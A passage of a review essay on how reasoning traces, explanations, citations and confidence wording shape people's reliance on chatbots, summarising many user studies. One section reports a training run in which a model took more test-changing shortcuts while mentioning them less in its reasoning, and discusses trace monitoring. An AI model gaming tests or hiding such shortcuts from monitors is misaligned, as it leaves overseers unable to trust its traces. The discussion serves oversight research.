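Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any explanation. The explanation in favour scored highest, at 83%, though a different model had written it afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since most answers that came with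 one were wrong.

The results varied with how well people said they knew the problem. Those who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation or with the summary. On problems people said they could not solve, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. These groups are smaller still, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it conflicts with the idea that traces mislead the people who know least.

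### Advice from an AI that lacks one fact

Palod and colleagues' participants had only the explanation to rely on. Outside the laboratory, people often know something the AI does not. The person with back pain, for example, may once have had a stomach ulcer and not thought to mention it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a hiring exercise with 752 people. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether an employer would hire each new candidate. They predicted once alone and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned money for correct predictions. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for "personality fit", which counted for more than either of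 the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

Before each recommendation, a third of the participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another third saw one line of reasoning, and the rest saw three, all leading to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
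| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but agreement fell by about four points less if they could see its reasoning. This is good evidence that the reasoning persuaded them, because nothing in it could make up for the missing rating. Participants had also committed to a prediction beforehand, so they were not simply using the AI to avoid thinking. The length of the reasoning made no difference.

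"Crowds out" is a strong description of the effect on accuracy, because participants who saw reasoning still gained at least 15% from the extra rating. The gain is measured against the first 20 candidates, where greater trust in the AI had slightly improved accuracy. That left less room for improvement, so some of the smaller gain may reflect better decisions in the first half rather than worse ones in the second.

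Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro into short passages that imitate the summaries popular chatbots display. A raw trace may contain hesitations and abandoned attempts, which could make readers more cautious, so the result is most relevant to the edited versions that most users see.

### Gaps that readers do not notice

Even readers who examine the reasoning may miss its errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral judgement each, made up of a picture, a short text, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Participants answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or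 logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and inventions, but only about four in ten reported an error when a step was missing. Some of those may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported an error in reasoning that had none. Missing steps matter because Park and colleagues found them to be the most common flaw in six models' unaltered reasoning. When the researchers asked models to look for errors, the models also overlooked missing steps more often than other errors.

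The wording of the question probably lowered the figure for missing steps. An argument can leave out something important without containing a factual or logical error, so a participant who noticed the gap might reasonably have answered "no". But the question also prompted people to look for errors, which a chatbot does not do.

A missing step is also the most likely flaw in the ibuprofen example. An explanation could correctly describe how ibuprofen reduces inflammation, give the usual dose and recommend taking it with food, but not mention the anticoagulant. A reader would notice the omission only if they already knew that the other medicine mattered.

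Tone had a separate effect. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39%. If half of readers would report an error in neutral prose, about 38% would do so in confident prose. Participants' agreement and trust did not change.

Park and colleagues argue that people who agree with a verdict stop examining the reasoning. Agreement and trust did rise together, and both were lower among people who reported an error. But this could also be because finding a mistake led people to disagree. Contradictions and inventions in the reasoning also lowered agreement and trust substantially, so readers did respond to its quality.

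### Whether a trace is faithful

In all these experiments, the text could help or mislead people whether or not it was faithful to what the model had done, because a trace may contain a sound argument that readers can check even if the model didn't use it, or may faithfully record the model's mistakes.

Palod and colleagues review evidence that traces are often unfaithful. In some of the studies they cite, models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. In others, models produced correct answers after traces that made no sense to a human reader, and the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to that of the answer. Kambhampati co-wrote three of the papers behind this second point, so it relies heavily on one research group. Hao and colleagues inserted sentences into traces and state their finding in the title of their paper, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models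 Won't Say So*.

A trace can therefore affect an answer without being a full account of it. This is a problem for users who treat the trace as the reason for the answer. The steps may look like a careful expert's, and Palod and colleagues suspect that this makes them convincing. They note that researchers, too, have read human habits of thought into traces.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Researchers and developers also use traces to look for signs of misbehaviour. A model that learns by trial and reward sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Specialists call this reward hacking. If the plan appears in the trace, a person or another program can find it there.

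That works only as long as models continue to mention such plans. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, language about shortcuts in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

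A developer who watched only the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. The experiment involved one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to exclude reasoning from such penalties, which is Google's policy.

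Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write in a reasoning trace. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. A model with such control could more easily leave a shortcut out of its trace.

### Why the same trace can inform a monitor and mislead a user

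A monitor checks a trace for signs that the model is doing something it should not. One incriminating sentence can be enough to start an investigation, even if the rest of the trace is incomplete or wrong. A user wants to know whether the answer is right, so a missing or false step anywhere in the trace could matter.

Developers and users also see different amounts of evidence. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts during training and fails to mention 36.4% of them in its reasoning traces, the rate at the end of Google's run. A developer who read every trace perfectly would still find 636 shortcuts, more than enough to reveal the problem, and could then check the model's code and actions for the rest. The user asking about ibuprofen has a single trace and no second source unless they look for one.

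Many wrong answers also leave nothing for a monitor to detect. A model may need to plan a shortcut and may write the plan down, but it can go from a false belief about a medicine to bad advice without a plan or any sign of trouble in the text. The text's fluency may even make the advice more convincing, as the reasoning did in Chen and colleagues' hiring exercise.

The needs of the two audiences can conflict if a company trains its models to write traces that users like. Monitors rely on the same traces, and Google's accident suggests that a model rewarded for pleasant or reassuring reasoning might learn to leave out whatever the reward discouraged. It is safer to keep the trace for monitoring and give the user a separate explanation, perhaps with arguments both for and against the answer.

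OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of reasoning traces. This also keeps the raw traces from outside researchers such as Hao and colleagues. A company could give researchers the raw traces without showing them to every user.

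## Experiments with sources, confidence and stated limits

Besides explanations, users in surveys often ask for sources, signs of confidence and statements of limits. Researchers have tested all of these, but many experiments measure only how much people trust an answer, not what they do with it. A warning may make users more accurate even though they like the chatbot less, and a link may make the chatbot more popular but its users less accurate.

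### Links that most people do not open

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and grew suspicious when they saw contradictions within an explanation. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta.

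Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own answers correct |
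|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

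Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers. On a seven-point scale, confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Some of the increase when Theta was wrong may have been justified, since more people rejected the wrong answer when they saw sources, but about two-thirds still accepted it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% for people who had none. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people are more likely to open links.

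Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, something else about them could explain the difference, but the result fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions more easily than missing steps. Software that highlighted contradictions might help, but not with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

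### Citations that support nothing

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested bad links as well as good ones like Theta's. The 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

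People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so even these were not the chatbot's sources.

In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. A check meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them. The researchers did not test whether citations changed anyone's decisions.

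*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found the same weakness in a much larger sample, 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Reference links increased both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend. The increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented, and it was larger among people with less education. This experiment also measured attitudes and intentions, not whether people could tell a good answer from a bad one.

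These findings are compatible with the benefit that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025. A link can raise everyone's trust, mostly regardless of what the page contains, and can also correct the few people who read the page if it contains the right information. The person asking about ibuprofen would be safer with a link to the official leaflet if they opened it, but a link to an irrelevant page would only make the dangerous reply more believable.

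### Matching each claim to its evidence

When a chatbot links to a whole document, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a chatbot's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Readers can see which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

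The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had drafted. One was a comparison of four papers on Mars exploration, and the other was a defence of one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked. They used PaperTrail for one text and ordinary source citations for the other, in random order.

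| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but reliance did not change measurably. The study measured reliance as the similarity between the draft and the edited text, where a score of 1 meant no edits. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also edited less, but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

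Time pressure is the most likely reason that participants' greater doubt did not lead them to edit more. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per text, the system was slow, and over half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use and probably spent some of their limited time learning it.

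The study measured reliance by counting changed words, not corrected errors, so someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would get the same score as someone who never checked. The sample was also small. The study excluded 12 of its 38 participants, for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or being held up by the slow system, which left 26. PaperTrail may therefore have improved some participants' judgement without the study detecting it. Still, the participants were experienced researchers, the audience most likely to want claim-by-claim evidence, and many of them had no time to use it.

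### Calibration in a hundred answers

Checking sources takes effort, but a confidence indicator could show people at a glance which answers need checking. For this to work, the stated confidence must match how often the system is right. In a calibrated system, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidence levels to each answer.

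| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

calibration error = (60 ÷ 100 × 15) + (40 ÷ 100 × 5) = 11 points

Suppose a user never sees these figures and, because the prose is fluent, assumes that every answer is 90% likely to be right. Only 67 of the 100 answers are right, so the user's error is 23 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the user's error and the chatbot's, which is 12 points in this example.

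A useful confidence indicator must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. If a chatbot that is right 67% of the time attached "67%" to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the figure to decide which answers to check.

### What readers infer from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both properties in models and in people reading their answers. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and obtained each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. This avoids the problem that Liao and Wortman Vaughan described,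 in which a model divides its probability among several ways of saying the same thing.

Across all the experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The first 122 participants read explanations in the models' normal style. Their calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

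Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and their readers about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from their prose.

The other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence rose with the certainty of the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

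Developers can greatly change how often people rely on an answer by changing the few words that introduce it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The order of neighbouring phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between doubt and certainty is far too large for that.

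Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where a participant happened to see doubtful wording for a low-confidence answer or confident wording for a high-confidence one. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a chatbot that always matched its wording this way, so it remains untested whether people would learn to rely on such wording over time or stop noticing it.

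In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate, because they knew too little about subjects such as physics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

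This result depends on the task, because participants had to choose an answer and had nobody to ask. Outside the experiment, people can often wait and ask someone. After reading "I am not sure", the person with the two boxes of tablets can leave the ibuprofen alone until a pharmacist has answered, without having to work out the right answer. An experiment that let people postpone a decision or pay for advice would be a fairer test of how useful a confidence indicator is.

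### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to everyday conditions in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could follow links or search the internet. Three groups saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For one group, the answers expressed no doubt. For the second, some answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

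| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answers correct | Willingness to use the system, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people's decisions were about nine percentage points more accurate. People were also less willing to use the system, although their beliefs about how trustworthy it was did not change. Doubt expressed impersonally did not make people less willing to use the system, but its effect on accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

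People without AI did at least as well as any other group. Of these, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those whose AI expressed no doubt. This suggests that confident wrong answers do harm partly because people stop looking for other information. The system was wrong half the time by design, so the results don't show that people are better off without a more accurate one.

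Participants in the group shown first-person doubt were more likely to report searching the internet themselves after a doubtful answer than after a confident one. The doubt had no clear effect on whether they used links. Sohn, Hong and Park report in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that expressed doubt raised citation checking from 30% to 70%, but their study had only six participants.

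Li and Aral tested showing confidence with colour instead of words, highlighting uncertain text in orange and, in one version, confident text in green. Highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share. They conclude that it has this effect whether the displayed confidence is high or low, but both versions contained orange, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to an answer highlighted entirely in green. The drop in trust also does not show whether people became more careful with the right sentences.

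### When the model misjudges itself

Even a clear confidence indicator can mislead users if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercially available models on tasks of varying difficulty and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

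This pattern is bad for users, who most need a warning when a question is hard. Suppose a medicines app displays "90% sure" next to its answers about unusual drug combinations but gets only 70% of them right. A user who understands the display will expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get 30. Matching the wording to the model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues propose, would repeat the error in words.

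A developer could test the app on questions with known answers and adjust the displayed figure, in this case from 90% to 70%. The adjustment would have to suit the type of question. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on short factual ones. A correction based on trivia could therefore make the figures for medical questions less accurate. For outsiders to judge the indicator, the developer would have to publish how often answers at each confidence level were right, on questions like those users ask. A system card could include these results, which would let researchers check the confidence figures that users see.

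### Describing the whole system

A source or a confidence level applies to a single answer. Descriptions of a whole system, such as those in model cards, are harder to test because their effect may be spread over many later decisions.

Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Transparent*, asked 335 people online to consider written scenarios involving AI systems, in the role of either an operator or an end-user. The scenarios included lower-risk and higher-risk systems. The researchers measured attitudes before and after participants saw a structured description of the system. Perceived competence rose in both roles. Trust rose only among operators, and acceptance of the systems hardly changed in either role.

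The difference between the roles supports the argument that one description will not serve every audience. It is less certain that the description caused the increases. Everyone saw it, so there was no comparison group to show whether ratings would have risen anyway when people answered the same questions twice. The scenarios also gave participants no AI output to accept or reject, so the study cannot show whether the operators' greater trust was deserved.

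Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own text on how its AI search works, including its pros and cons. The text resembles a plain summary of limits, but Google also reassures readers in it that drawing on "high quality web results" helps to "significantly mitigate" problems such as invented facts, which makes it partly an advertisement. The researchers measured the text's effect on trust and sharing, not on decisions.

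Researchers have studied procedural information even less in these experiments. Anik (2020), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed accounts of training data for end-users, arguing that developers rarely tell the people affected about it. These accounts might help someone decide whether a system suits people like them.

None of the experiments described here gave end-users a model card, or a neutral summary of a system's limits, and then scored their decisions. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could give half of the participants a short statement that a chatbot often misses dangerous drug combinations, then ask everyone questions about medicines and other subjects. If the statement worked, people who had read it would check more of the chatbot's answers about medicines without rejecting good answers on other subjects.

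### How people question real chatbots

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and the questions are seldom their own. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages. The pairs came from two collections, one of publicly shared chats and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute.

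In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model labelled each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed the answer, or accepting if the user carried on. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies.

The chatbot invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of its answers, but only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a small audit suggested that about a third of the detected phrases were false positives. Correcting for this reduces the ratio between the two figures from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

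The figure for web addresses probably understates how often users saw them. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contained a web address, but each Perplexity response that Kim and colleagues collected for their 2025 experiment came with five to ten sources. Some links are evidently lost when people export or share a conversation. Biswas and Lin limit the finding to the released records, and their argument does not depend on the exact ratio. An audit that gave credit for phrases like "research shows" would reward a chatbot for sounding well sourced.

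In real chatbot use, expressions of doubt had a much weaker association with users' behaviour than the experiments might suggest. After allowing for topic, length and other differences, the researchers found that the ratio of users who checked an answer to those who accepted it was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. If 20 users checked an ordinary answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check an uncertain one for every 100 who accepted it. The experiments isolated the effect of clear phrases at the start of short answers, whereas real chatbots scatter cautious words through long ones, and users may have learned to ignore them. Chatbots may also express doubt more often on questions where users would have behaved differently anyway.

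Relative to accepting, checking and challenging were each more than 70% higher after answers that contained a web address. This seems to conflict with the finding that links increase trust, but the records are not enough to establish cause. People who are already sceptical may ask for links, and a link may give them something to dispute.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted writing help. Faulty code soon fails, whereas bad medical advice may give no sign of a problem until later.

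The records do not show whether the answers were right, so they cannot show whether users questioned the ones that deserved it. They also omit anything users did outside the chatbot. Someone who read a doubtful answer about ibuprofen and called a pharmacist would have left no trace, or would count as accepting the answer if they came back and changed the subject. Biswas and Lin could observe only the checking that users did by asking the chatbot itself. A user who types "Are you sure?" gets a second opinion from the system that gave the first, whereas nearly all the people who answered medical questions without AI in the 2024 experiment looked elsewhere.
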